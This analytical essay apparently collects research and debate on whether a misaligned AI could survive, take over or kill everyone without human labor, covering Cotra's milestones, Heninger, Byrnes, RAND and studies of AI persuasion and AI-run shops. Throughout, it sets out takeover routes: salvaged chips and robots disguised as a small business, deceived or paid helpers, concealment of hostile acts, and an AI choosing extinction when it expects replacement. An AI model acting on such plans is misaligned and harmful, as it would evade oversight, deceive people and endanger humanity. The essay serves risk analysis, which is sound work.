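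| Parity | Losing modern AI would slow research more than losing the researchers | Losing modern AI would cut production more than losing the workers | Early 2030 |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without people | Production would rise without people | Within a year of parity |

Redwood Research reports that her date for research parity is a median, meaning she thinks it is as likely to be too early as too late. Greenblatt's median is a year later.

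In April 2026, Cotra thought AI had probably not reached adequacy in research. She expected that agents working alone would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody would hand research over to barely adequate agents, so the milestone could pass unnoticed. She expected progress to speed up after parity, with the equivalent of millions of researchers working on AI instead of the current thousands.

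In her account, research leads to production because the resulting AI systems would learn new skills from far less data. Those skills would include mining, electrical engineering, chip-making and the control of actuators, which are devices such as robot arms and valves that turn a signal into physical action. The remaining work would mostly be building enough actuators and putting AI in charge of them. She told 80,000 Hours that AI systems better than any human expert at computer work could probably use human labor to build the first actuators.

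Production adequacy is a weaker condition than self-sufficiency. If an AI lost 62,500 of its million chips a year and machines alone could make 1,000, production would be adequate, but the AI's supply of chips would still shrink. If machines alone could make 100,000, the supply would grow, even if losing human workers had cut output by 95 percent, from two million. An AI could therefore become self-sufficient well before production reached parity.

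Production supremacy comes much later. By then, Cotra argues, people would be worse than useless in any physical contest with a clear result, from mining ore to blowing something up. Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could take over easily if they wanted to, so this milestone would come too late to serve as a warning.

### Where a yes-or-no test fails

Self-sufficiency may be too strict aThreshold or come too late to serve as a warning. Suppose an AI knows how to run the whole stack but controls only a few hundred robots. It is dependent by Cotra's definition, but if everyone died tonight, its survival would depend on its power supply. On an ordinary grid, it might last about a day. With a solar microgrid that could run unattended for months, it might have time to use its robots to build more. Greenblatt's version of production parity allows a short period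 for AI to repurpose existing robots and factories. Without such an allowance, an AI that needed a month to reorganize would be classed as no less dependent than today's chatbots.

An AI that could survive for decades but not grow is not self-sufficient either, and neither is one that lives by scavenging, because its supply is finite. If abandoned data centers held one million working chips and the AI needed 10,000 of them, the supply would last about 71 years, even if unused chips failed as fast as running ones, at 6.25 percent a year. This estimate ignores failures of pumps, batteries and other equipment, and the AI would need robots able to fetch and install the chips. Still, it would have decades to learn how to make new ones. Such an AI may already no longer depend on living people, even though it is not self-sufficient.

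The opposite problem arises if machines run almost the entire stack, but still rely on a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and follow an AI's instructions through earpieces. The AI is not self-sufficient, because it would eventually stop if those people died. But it would be very odd to treat it as no more dangerous than an AI that needs tens of millions of trained workers.

Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, people still do odd jobs throughout the stack, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable. A full test would require removing everyone at once. Companies could test one site at a time, but a factory that ran for a month without staff would show only that it could run while people kept its suppliers and power plants going. Microsoft's test of sealed servers off Orkney had the same limitation. A misaligned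 AI that managed the whole stack might know whether people were replaceable before its owners did. Cotra warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before adopting safety measures. She suggests watching for earlier signs, since an AI that attempted a takeover while still dependent on people would presumably try to reduce that dependence.

### Counting the people AI still needs

Most of these cases are easier to describe by the smallest human workforce that could keep a given amount of AI running for a given time. That workforce would be close to zero for the scavenging AI over the next few decades and one thousand people for the AI with the earpieces. Cotra told Lee that weaker milestones of this kind would probably be more useful to policymakers than full self-sufficiency. She also said it matters a great deal for takeover whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000.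 Once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers might be enough.

In the economy she imagined, a thousand people would work alongside millions of robots, doing leftover tasks like those in nearly automated factories today, such as picking things up and putting them down. Lee did not believe the number could fall that low. Mining, logging, cable repair and other jobs each involve a small share of work that machines cannot do, and one group of workers living in one place could not cover them all. He was sure the total would be more than thousands, but he did not know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

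Lee also argued that an AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could use bad robots instead, even ones that broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them. A stack that needs exactly a thousand people might therefore not last long, because the AI could soon do without them.

Lee's case for a high number is strongest for an AI that wants to keep a whole modern economy going, with all its products and their ingredients. An AI that gave up most of those products would have fewer mines and cables to maintain. Lee may well be right about the AI industry as it exists but wrong about the smallest version that could survive, so anyone giving a count should state how much AI it covers and for how long.

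The kind of worker an AI needs matters as much as the number. If it needs n workers and q people can do the job, it runs short only when more than q − n of them refuse. Suppose it needs 9,000 of the world's 10,000 experts on some machine. A strike by 1,001 of them would stop it. If it instead needs 1,000 people who can carry boxes and follow spoken instructions, it can choose from billions, and nearly all of them would have to refuse. An AI that could talk an untrained person through an expert's job would therefore be harder for workers to stop, even before it had replaced any of them with robots.

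## Whether killing everyone would also destroy the AI

An AI that can choose its workers from billions of people can tolerate many refusals, but if it killed everyone, it would have no one left to choose from. In an essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger calls this suicide for the AI and points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone on Earth died tomorrow, the AI would not have won, because nobody would be running its power plants or making its chips.

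Heninger allows that an AI might manage these jobs alone, but it could not be sure beforehand. If it killed everyone before finding out, it would be risking its survival on skills it had never used. He considers four ways around this problem: the AI could work out the skills, test them first, make the experts work for it, or not care whether it survives.

### Heninger's replies to four objections

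Heninger argues that even if an AI could work out the missing skills, it would still need to try them before it could rely on them. Robots with hands as good as a person's would greatly reduce the risk to the AI but not remove it, since most people could not repair a turbine even though they have good hands.

In a comment on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI), a copy of the essay on another site, one reader suspected that a future AI could recover any knowledge people have, provided it knew the skill had existed and could see and handle objects as well as a person.

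Heninger and this reader could both be right, because an AI might be able to learn a skill eventually without getting it right the first time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running the AI production stack takes 100 separate skills, and that an AI has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right on the first attempt. Its chance of getting all 100 right is then only 37 percent. If it can retry whatever went wrong once, with the same odds, that chance rises to 99 percent. An AI that loses its electricity within a day has time for very few retries, so it has more need to test everything in advance than one with its own power supply and years of working hardware.

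An AI could remove much of the uncertainty by testing the skills first, but Heninger thinks people would notice. People would find it hard to tell whether a very capable AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or running its own power grid. They might ask an AI to prove that it could reproduce itself, for example by designing von Neumann probes (hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves), but he considers that request obviously dangerous.

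This reply works well against an AI that builds a chip factory in secret, but less well if companies run the tests themselves. Cotra expects AI developers and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and every job they automate would give an AI evidence that machines can do it. Nobody would find this suspicious, because it would be ordinary business. The AI would then have far less to guess, though it still would not know whether all the automated parts could keep each other running without people.

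Heninger also concedes that an AI could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills until it had learned those skills itself. He thinks this would be hard because the AI would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries, rather than a small group it had chosen, which would be much easier to persuade. His reply depends on the AI needing those particular experts, and it might need them less if it could instruct other people through an earpiece.

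An AI that took this route would not kill everyone, at least not at first. Even the reader who thought an AI could recover any human skill expected that the easiest and quickest way for a greedy AI to become self-sufficient would involve keeping some people alive, possibly for several generations. The number could be small. If an AI needed 20 million workers, and each relied on nine other people for food, medicine and everything else, it would need 200 million people, or 2 to 3 percent of those now alive. Killing the rest would disrupt industries the AI relied on, which gives it a reason to spare them, though a weaker one than needing them.

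The last objection Heninger considers is that the AI might not care about dooming itself. He answers that Yudkowsky's scenario assumes an AI with long-term goals, and such an AI must survive to pursue them. He is not sure that AI systems would have long-term goals. Without such goals, his argument would not apply, but an AI would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. He admits that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do the same.

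Not every long-term goal requires an AI to survive. An AI with the goal of making more and more of something would have to survive, or leave a successor, to keep making it. An AI whose only goal was to end some human activity permanently could achieve that by killing everyone, even if it stopped working an hour later. Heninger's argument applies to the first kind of goal but not the second. Most discussions of takeover are about the first kind, but nobody knows which goals a misaligned system would have.

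An AI could also want to survive but not understand what its survival requires. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* imagined a fairly weak system that acts out the role of a villain, takes over much of the world's computing power and communications, and does terrible damage. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call technicians, but the phones no longer work and everyone who could have answered is dead. The reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. Dependence on humans can deter only an AI that understands it, and today's systems are very good at some tasks but fail oddly at others.

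The Victorian writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people well because machines could not exist without them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that dependence can favor behavior that benefits people, but only if people also reward that behavior by helping well-behaved AI systems multiply. An AI population that relies entirely on human upkeep cannot outlast the people who provide it, whatever its goals, while a sufficiently independent one can keep growing as the human population declines. Dependence therefore limits how long an AI would last after killing everyone, but does not prevent it from killing them.

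### Independence first

Several critics thought Heninger was arguing against a plan no competent AI would adopt. One reader wrote that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have noticed that it needed a power supply and would have secured its independence beforehand.

Yudkowsky holds this view himself. In an online discussion about how best to explain the danger, another participant suggested leaving out exotic technology and focusing on simpler ways an AI might kill people. Yudkowsky objected that this would leave his argument incomplete, because an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers turned on. He and Heninger would therefore both expect an AI that wants to survive to become independent before killing everyone.

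Heninger and Yudkowsky disagree about how visible that step would be. Heninger pictures chip factories and power grids, which people would see. Yudkowsky expects new technology that people might not see, such as altered algae that copy themselves in sunlight and build computing hardware. Yudkowsky denied that a moderately intelligent AI could use existing robots to rebuild a collapsed world economy, although he thought a superintelligent one probably could. The other participant in that discussion replied that an AI would not need to restore the whole economy, since most of it exists to feed, house, heal and entertain people. That is a reasonable point, and it makes the task much smaller, but the AI would need chips most, and the chip industry would be no simpler.

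Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, describes three possibilities in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. An AI without robots could kill everyone, but it would also destroy itself. It could also rule the world without robots by making people work for it. Only an AI that wants to rule a world without people needs machines that can work without human help. Turchin considers microscopic machines the best candidate for this, but ordinary robots a workable alternative.

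### RAND's four conditions

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, arrived at a similar requirement when they studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three kinds of threat and asked only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

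They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that an AI would need four things to do it:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to carry on without people to support it.

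Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

The fourth condition follows from how hard it is to kill everyone. Society would collapse well before the last people died, and the AI would have to keep acting after that to reach the survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's judgment that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". That judgment applies to present infrastructure and will become less certain as machines take over more of the maintenance.

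Vermeer's figures also suggest that an AI would lose the workers it depends on long before humans went extinct. If 99.99 percent of people died, more than 800,000 would remain, and he thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But 800,000 scattered survivors could not do work that now takes tens of millions of people. An AI that wanted to keep running on today's infrastructure would therefore have a reason to avoid catastrophes much smaller than extinction.

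RAND's condition is easier for an AI to meet than the one in Heninger's argument. The AI would have to last only until everyone was dead, which might mean a few years on stored parts, whereas pursuing long-term goals afterward would require it to last indefinitely. The fourth condition may not apply in every case. The Sociable's account of one of the three scenarios lists only three minimum requirements, and surviving without maintainers is not among them. If a disaster would go on to kill everyone after the AI had stopped, the AI would not need to outlive its workforce to cause extinction.

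In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND should have considered how an AI could take control before considering how it could kill everyone. Those who seize power, it argued, seldom do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in this way could become independent of humans later and then cause extinction at any time, if it wanted to.

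This is a good objection to treating the four conditions as a checklist that an AI must complete before it becomes dangerous. The Dutch example proves less, because the Netherlands surrendered to an invading army that could carry out further threats. An AI would need a comparable way to make people obey. Until it became independent, it would also have the same reason as any occupier to keep the local workforce alive.

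### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

A reader at AI Impacts complained that Heninger had not tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and had therefore missed obvious partial solutions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to do so in an online exchange with a skeptic who thought most takeover stories ignored supply chains.

The skeptic did not deny that AI could take over in the long run, but thought it would take at least a year of real-world experiments to develop technology that didn't need long supply chains. Until then, the skeptic argued, any robots and solar-powered chips would depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months if it collapsed. The skeptic guessed that an AI that took over before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to become able to keep producing robots, because easily reached resources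 would be scarcer and it would have very little computing power.

Byrnes asked the skeptic to imagine that every human drops dead at the same moment, leaving one AI about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. It can run another copy of itself with each additional chip and panel the robots salvage, and the robots can build more robots from scrap for the copies to control. Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months. He did not claim the scenario was realistic, but used it to find out exactly where he and the skeptic disagreed.

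He could not think of anything that would. Solar cells work for about 30 years, and he had seen reports of GPUs lasting for decades. An AI that could not replace its chips would also keep them free of dust and much cooler than the manufacturer requires. He expected the robots to find usable chips in every house on the street and hundreds of millions more in data centers. If one robot broke, the other could repair it. The robots would not have to be very good. For about $20,000, students had built clumsy robots without fingers that could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person controlled them, and engineers could make impressive mechanical hands from parts that are easy to get.

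Byrnes granted that the AI would need a long time before it could make new chips, but he thought it could use a much simpler method than the chip industry does. ASML's most advanced machines print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. An electron beam can draw even finer patterns, and Byrnes considers the equipment vastly easier to build. This method is too slow for any company to use for mass production, but an AI with no customers or competitors could make up for that by filling square-kilometer warehouses with millions of these machines.

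The skeptic answered that the power generators would break down, leaving the AI without electricity for its chips or anything else within two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Where he lives, home solar systems shut down when the grid does, so the AI would have to rewire the panel. He thought a resourceful electrical engineer, or an AI with a robot, could do that with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panel.

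The skeptic then admitted to having missed that the AI ran on solar power alone. The skeptic agreed that in that setup an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, "painfully and slowly", and would threaten human existence if misaligned. But the skeptic still held that an AI emerging into today's world would need months or years to reach such a position, and that people could use that time.

The skeptic was right to concede, because Una's estimate that most of the grid would be dark within a day matters only to an AI that uses the grid. But the concession depends on large assumptions about the AI. Byrnes's AI is far more efficient than today's largest models, its robots are already in place, and it has nothing to do except survive.

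### What the thought experiment depends on

The amount of computing power the AI needs matters most, because Byrnes's answer to the problem of grid failure works only if that amount is very small. Byrnes assumes that one chip, or less, could run an AI as capable as a person. Suppose that a rooftop solar system produces 1,000 watts on average over day and night, and that a chip and its cooling use about the same. One rooftop can then power one chip. An AI that needed 10,000 chips would need 10,000 rooftops producing 10 megawatts in total, cables to connect them, and enough batteries to get through every night, so it would have to build and maintain a small grid.

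The chips would also have to work together. The largest current models run on groups of specialized chips with fast connections between them, and graphics cards collected from people's homes would be a poor substitute. Byrnes expects future systems to be much more efficient and notes that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The skeptic also expects efficiency to improve, but thinks the first systems able to transform the world will need more computing power than Byrnes assumes. If so, the earliest dangerous AI systems would be the least able to survive in this way. They could still salvage whole data centers, but that would take more labor and power than two robots and a solar panel could provide.

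Others have questioned the robots. A robot made from old car parts will probably be less precise than the one that built it, and the work also wears out the builder. For the number of robots to grow, each must on average contribute to more than one new robot before it breaks down for good. If a robot lasts L years and builds b new ones a year, the condition is

b × L > 1.

A robot that lasts two years and takes one year to build another can more than replace itself, since b × L (copies built per year times lifespan in years) is 2. If its copies last nine months and each needs a year to build the next one, b × L is 0.75, and the population shrinks with each generation. A robot cooking a meal under a person's control is no evidence that it can make a good motor or gearbox. Robots could salvage those parts from factories, and would have to for a long time.

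Two robots would also leave little margin for breakdowns. Suppose that each has a 10 percent chance in any month of breaking down so badly that only another robot can repair it, and that the repair takes the rest of the month. Each month, there is a 1 percent chance that both break down, leaving nothing to repair them. Over five years, the chance of this happening is about 45 percent. With four robots, it falls to about 0.6 percent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out fires and storms that could destroy all the robots together. Still, they suggest that the first few months would be the most dangerous for the AI, and that even a small workshop full of robots would be much safer than Byrnes's pair. In a similar discussion prompted by Turchin's essay, one participant noted that a single factory might contain a thousand robots.

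The supply of salvage seems less of a problem, at least for chips. At the failure rate in *DumpsterCluster*, a million salvaged chips could last about 71 years for an AI that needed 10,000 working chips, and Byrnes expects the robots to find hundreds of millions. Batteries, motors and pumps would probably fail sooner, so the AI would have to learn to make those first. They are older and simpler to make than chips, and an AI with decades to practice would have a fair chance of succeeding.

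Byrnes's plan for new chips is harder to believe. Electron beams would replace only the step that prints the patterns. The AI would still need extremely pure silicon, dozens of chemicals and equipment for all the other steps, and its robots would have to build millions of slow machines. He may be right that a chip industry could be much simpler than today's, because companies designed the existing one to make chips cheaply at a large scale, but nobody has built the simpler version. He argues that the AI would eventually succeed mainly because it would have so much time.

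### Being able to survive and being willing to bet on it

Even if an AI could probably survive in an empty world, it might have better options. Suppose that it cares only about whether it can still pursue its goals in the distant future. Let s be the probability that it manages this after killing everyone now, and let w be the probability that it manages it in some other way, such as waiting for better robots or keeping people at work. Killing everyone now makes sense for the AI only if

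s > w.

Byrnes argues that s could be fairly high under the right conditions, and Heninger argues that it would be lower than w. Both can be true. If an AI had a 60 percent chance of surviving on salvage and a 90 percent chance of getting what it wanted by waiting, killing everyone would be foolish, even though the AI would probably survive. Yudkowsky describes an AI that conceals every hostile act while it improves its odds from 90 to 99 percent, and such an AI would not accept odds of 60 percent.

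The comparison can also favor killing everyone. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next week might put w at 5 percent. If it had a 10 percent chance of surviving alone, it would do better to take that chance, even though it would most likely destroy itself too. Heninger calls killing everyone without tested skills an unacceptable risk, but that assumes the AI would otherwise have a good future.

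Cheap preparations could also raise s. Heninger's point about detection applies to an AI that tries to reproduce the entire supply chain before it acts. An AI that planned to start with salvage would need far less: a copy of itself on a few servers, solar panels, batteries, and robots that can repair one another. People could easily mistake this setup for an ordinary small business. It would not make the AI self-sufficient by Cotra's definition, and it might fail for any of the reasons above, but it might still be enough for an AI that expected to be shut down anyway.

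## Getting people to do the work by payment, deception or persuasion

Even an AI that planned to run on a few servers, solar panels and robots would first need people to buy, deliver and connect them. The second premise of the argument from human labor is that a misaligned AI cannot get people to do such work against their interests. Without using force, an AI could try to pay, deceive or persuade them. The hardest jobs to fill would be those that require a person to know the plan and keep it secret.

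### Four kinds of helper

Helpers differ mainly in how much they know. A paid worker does a job for money without knowing that the employer is an AI or what the work is for. A deceived helper believes a false story, for example that a building full of servers belongs to a medical charity. A persuaded helper agrees with a cause the AI argued for. A willing ally knows that the AI has goals of its own and helps it anyway.

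| Helper | What they can supply | How the AI loses them |
|---|---|---|
| Paid worker | Almost any job that people already do for wages | The money runs out, somebody offers more, or a bank or website closes the AI's account |
| Deceived helper | Work or access they would refuse if they knew its purpose | They learn the truth, and may report it |
| Persuaded helper | Signatures, donations, votes and public pressure | The belief fades, or somebody argues them out of it |
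| Willing ally | Secrecy, a legal name for contracts and property, and cover when others grow suspicious | They change their minds, get a better offer or get caught |

Helpers can move from one category to another. A paid worker who asks what the job is for and is told a lie becomes a deceived helper, and one who learns the truth and stays becomes an ally. The more a helper knows, the more losing them harms the AI. An ally who quits can describe the whole plan to the police, while an electrician who quits has little to tell them and the AI can hire another.

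### Why help might be easy to get

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks readers of his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization on Earth using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they have no bodies here, and about AI for the same reason. He estimates that whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

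Those copies could recruit allies by manipulation, deception or threats, or by honestly promising to treat their helpers well once AI was in charge. The AI would give its allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and acquire property in their own names. Because the property would officially belong to people, Karnofsky expects that the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect. The plan he describes needs relatively few allies, since one person can lease a building that holds thousands of chips.

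In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could get outside help by paying people, tricking them or just asking. They compare this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

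These examples support only part of the argument. A crime boss has usually built his organization before he goes to prison, and the people who carry out his orders have met him and know what happens to people who disobey. The parade is good evidence that a false message can draw a crowd, even by accident, but the people who came gave up only an evening that they expected to enjoy.

### Lee's objection

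Timothy B. Lee thinks this argument misunderstands persuasion. In his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, he points out that we trust old friends more than strangers, and people who seem similar to us more than people who don't. In-person conversations also tend to be more persuasive than phone calls or emails. An AI would have no friends or family and could not meet anyone face to face. He therefore doubts that it could win over the co-conspirators a takeover would need, who would have to stay loyal and silent for months or years.

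Lee added a second obstacle when he answered readers of a later Understanding AI article. Much of what an AI would need to know is scattered across a company or a whole industry, so it would have to ask many people. If employees started getting strangely specific questions from a stranger, Lee expected the company to notice the pattern and tell them to stop answering. One reader asked whether large organizations were really so good at resisting phishing, in which fake messages trick employees into giving something away. Phishing does work, but it usually needs only one careless click, which is much less than Lee's conspirators would have to give.

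Lee's point about strangers is less convincing now than it was in 2023, when it was natural to picture a rogue AI writing to people who had never heard of it. Many companies have since given AI systems ordinary office work, and a system that already handles a factory's maintenance records could ask about a machine's settings without surprising anyone.

His point about secrecy is stronger, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose that each person who knows the plan has a chance p of revealing it within a year. If n people know it, the chance that it stays secret for the year is

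(1 − p)^n.

If each ally has a 5 percent chance of leaking the secret, ten allies will all keep it about 60 percent of the time, and a hundred will do so less than 1 percent of the time. The 5 percent figure is invented, and a leak does damage only if somebody believes it. Still, a large conspiracy would very likely fail even if each member were quite reliable.

However, the formula counts only people who know the plan, and a large project can have very few of them. Most of the tens of thousands of workers on the Manhattan Project, Lee's own example, did not know they were building a bomb. But they knew they were working for their own government in wartime, which gave them a reason not to ask questions, and the project had guards and censors. An AI would need another way to discourage questions, and the obvious one is to give people normal jobs at normal wages.

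### Whether upkeep needs conspirators at all

Most of the work that AI depends on involves no secret. People do it for wages, and an AI's owner would keep paying them as long as nobody had identified the AI as misaligned. Lee's objection applies only to projects that people would recognize as harmful, such as building a weapon.

If the AI were discovered, its owner would presumably stop running it, and it would need a copy of itself somewhere else, with its own money and a building. Running only a few thousand chips next to a hydroelectric dam might take a few dozen workers. Thirty people at $100,000 each would cost $3 million a year, a modest sum for a business. They would not have to be loyal, as long as they did not connect their employer with the AI in the news.

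A discovered AI could hide behind a small company that rents a warehouse, but this would not work for the whole AI production stack. The managers of TSMC and ASML, and their governments, would know that the AI had been discovered and would decide whom to supply. The AI could therefore probably pay for upkeep on a small scale for some years, but it would have much more trouble getting new chips.

### AI systems that already hire and manage people

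Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies AI safety, has put AI agents in charge of real shops. The agent at its Stockholm café is called Mona and runs on Google's Gemini. According to PBS's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), Mona oversees nearly everything from hiring to inventory, while human baristas make the coffee. The café was still losing money in November 2026. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

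Hiring seems to have been the easy part. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted job listings, screened resumes, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without human help.

Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco, managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) shows that Luna found it much harder to manage people than to recruit them. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It also wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only issued warnings and arranged more training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs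 told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Luna makes many smaller decisions alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in its name, lists decisions that no human approved in advance, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to employees' schedules. But when a checkout tool broke, Luna had to ask Andon Labs for help.

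Neither shop tests whether an AI could employ people without a person or company backing it. Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease and formally employs the staff there on guaranteed pay, so nobody's income depends on Luna alone. An AI acting against its developer's wishes would need some other person or company, either an ally or someone it had deceived, to sign contracts and open bank accounts. The shops' losses matter less, because a small shop depends on customers who walk in, whereas Karnofsky expects AI systems to earn money through trading and research, which they can do entirely by computer.

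Some websites let software hire people directly. The best-known, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI agent that hires a person gains that person's physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings collected from RentAHuman and a smaller competitor on May 31, 2026. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779. Of these, 48.5 percent asked for action in the physical world, and 19.4 percent asked for work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. But only 72 came from accounts labeled as an agent or bot, compared with 676 from those labeled as human. The rest of the market was nearly empty. One competing site had no jobs in May and four in August.

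Those labels may undercount posters that are software. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), an earlier study of 303 RentAHuman listings, used account identifiers to work out how each listing reached the site. About a third (99) came through channels built for programs, yet the site labeled all of those posters as human. Some may have been people using a program. Either way, workers on the site could not reliably tell whether their employer was a person or an AI, so they could easily become the first kind of helper in the table.

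The 303 listings drew 50,953 applications, although the median pay was only $25. It is unclear how much work people actually did. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker. One of the researchers applied for a small social media task, did it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. YeckehZaare likewise counted advertisements rather than finished jobs, and posters had canceled about half of the 779.

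An AI could also lose these workers quickly if the site screened its listings. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules and found that they would have flagged 52 listings, nearly all of them for real abuse such as fraud. But an AI that needs a transformer repaired could email an electrical contractor, as any other customer would, instead of using a website for odd jobs.

### Whether instructions can replace skill

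An AI can hire a contractor only if the contractor is willing to do the work. If the AI could coach beginners through skilled work, experts' refusal would matter much less.

The most relevant experiment suggests that AI in 2025 could not help novices do laboratory work, at least in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written test because the participants had to do the work with their hands.

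However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and the best systems have improved a great deal since then. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't prove that there was no effect. And biology may be a poor guide to upkeep, since swapping a server or moving coal with a bulldozer could be much easier to explain than laboratory technique. Still, the trial shows that access to a model's knowledge is not enough to make a beginner competent, which supports Lee's point about tacit knowledge.

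### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Changing somebody's opinion, getting them to do one task and keeping their loyalty are different achievements. Researchers have measured the first very well, but the second only for small tasks.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with skilled humans so far, with four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the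 debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its average reply had 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. An AI might lose part of its advantage in a spoken conversation, where it could talk no faster than a person can listen. The experiment compared humans and AI only in text, where AI is strongest, so Lee's claim that people persuade best in person could still be true.

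The results on deception are more worrying. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who can't spot false claims in a 14-minute chat might also believe a false account of what a job is for. But these participants had little at stake and no reason to check the claims.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Lee's conspirators would have to stay committed for about that long, and the experiment shows that one good conversation is not enough to keep them committed. An AI could keep talking to them, but nobody has tested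 what months of regular conversation would do.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. After talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

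*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, gives a better idea of which actions AI can get people to take. It reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

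The researchers also found that packing a conversation with facts changed opinions the most but got the fewest signatures. The AI changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, but most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause. If that pattern holds for larger requests, an AI looking for helpers would do better to find people who already share some goal with it than to convert its opponents. It could also hide its real purpose behind a cause that potential helpers like, and those who believed it would be both persuaded and deceived.

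The first experiment also included a task closer to work than signing a petition. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organization behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. The AI therefore had a large effect on signing, which took a minute, but a small and uncertain effect on a task that was only boring. Participants were also paid to talk to the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to get that much attention outside a survey.

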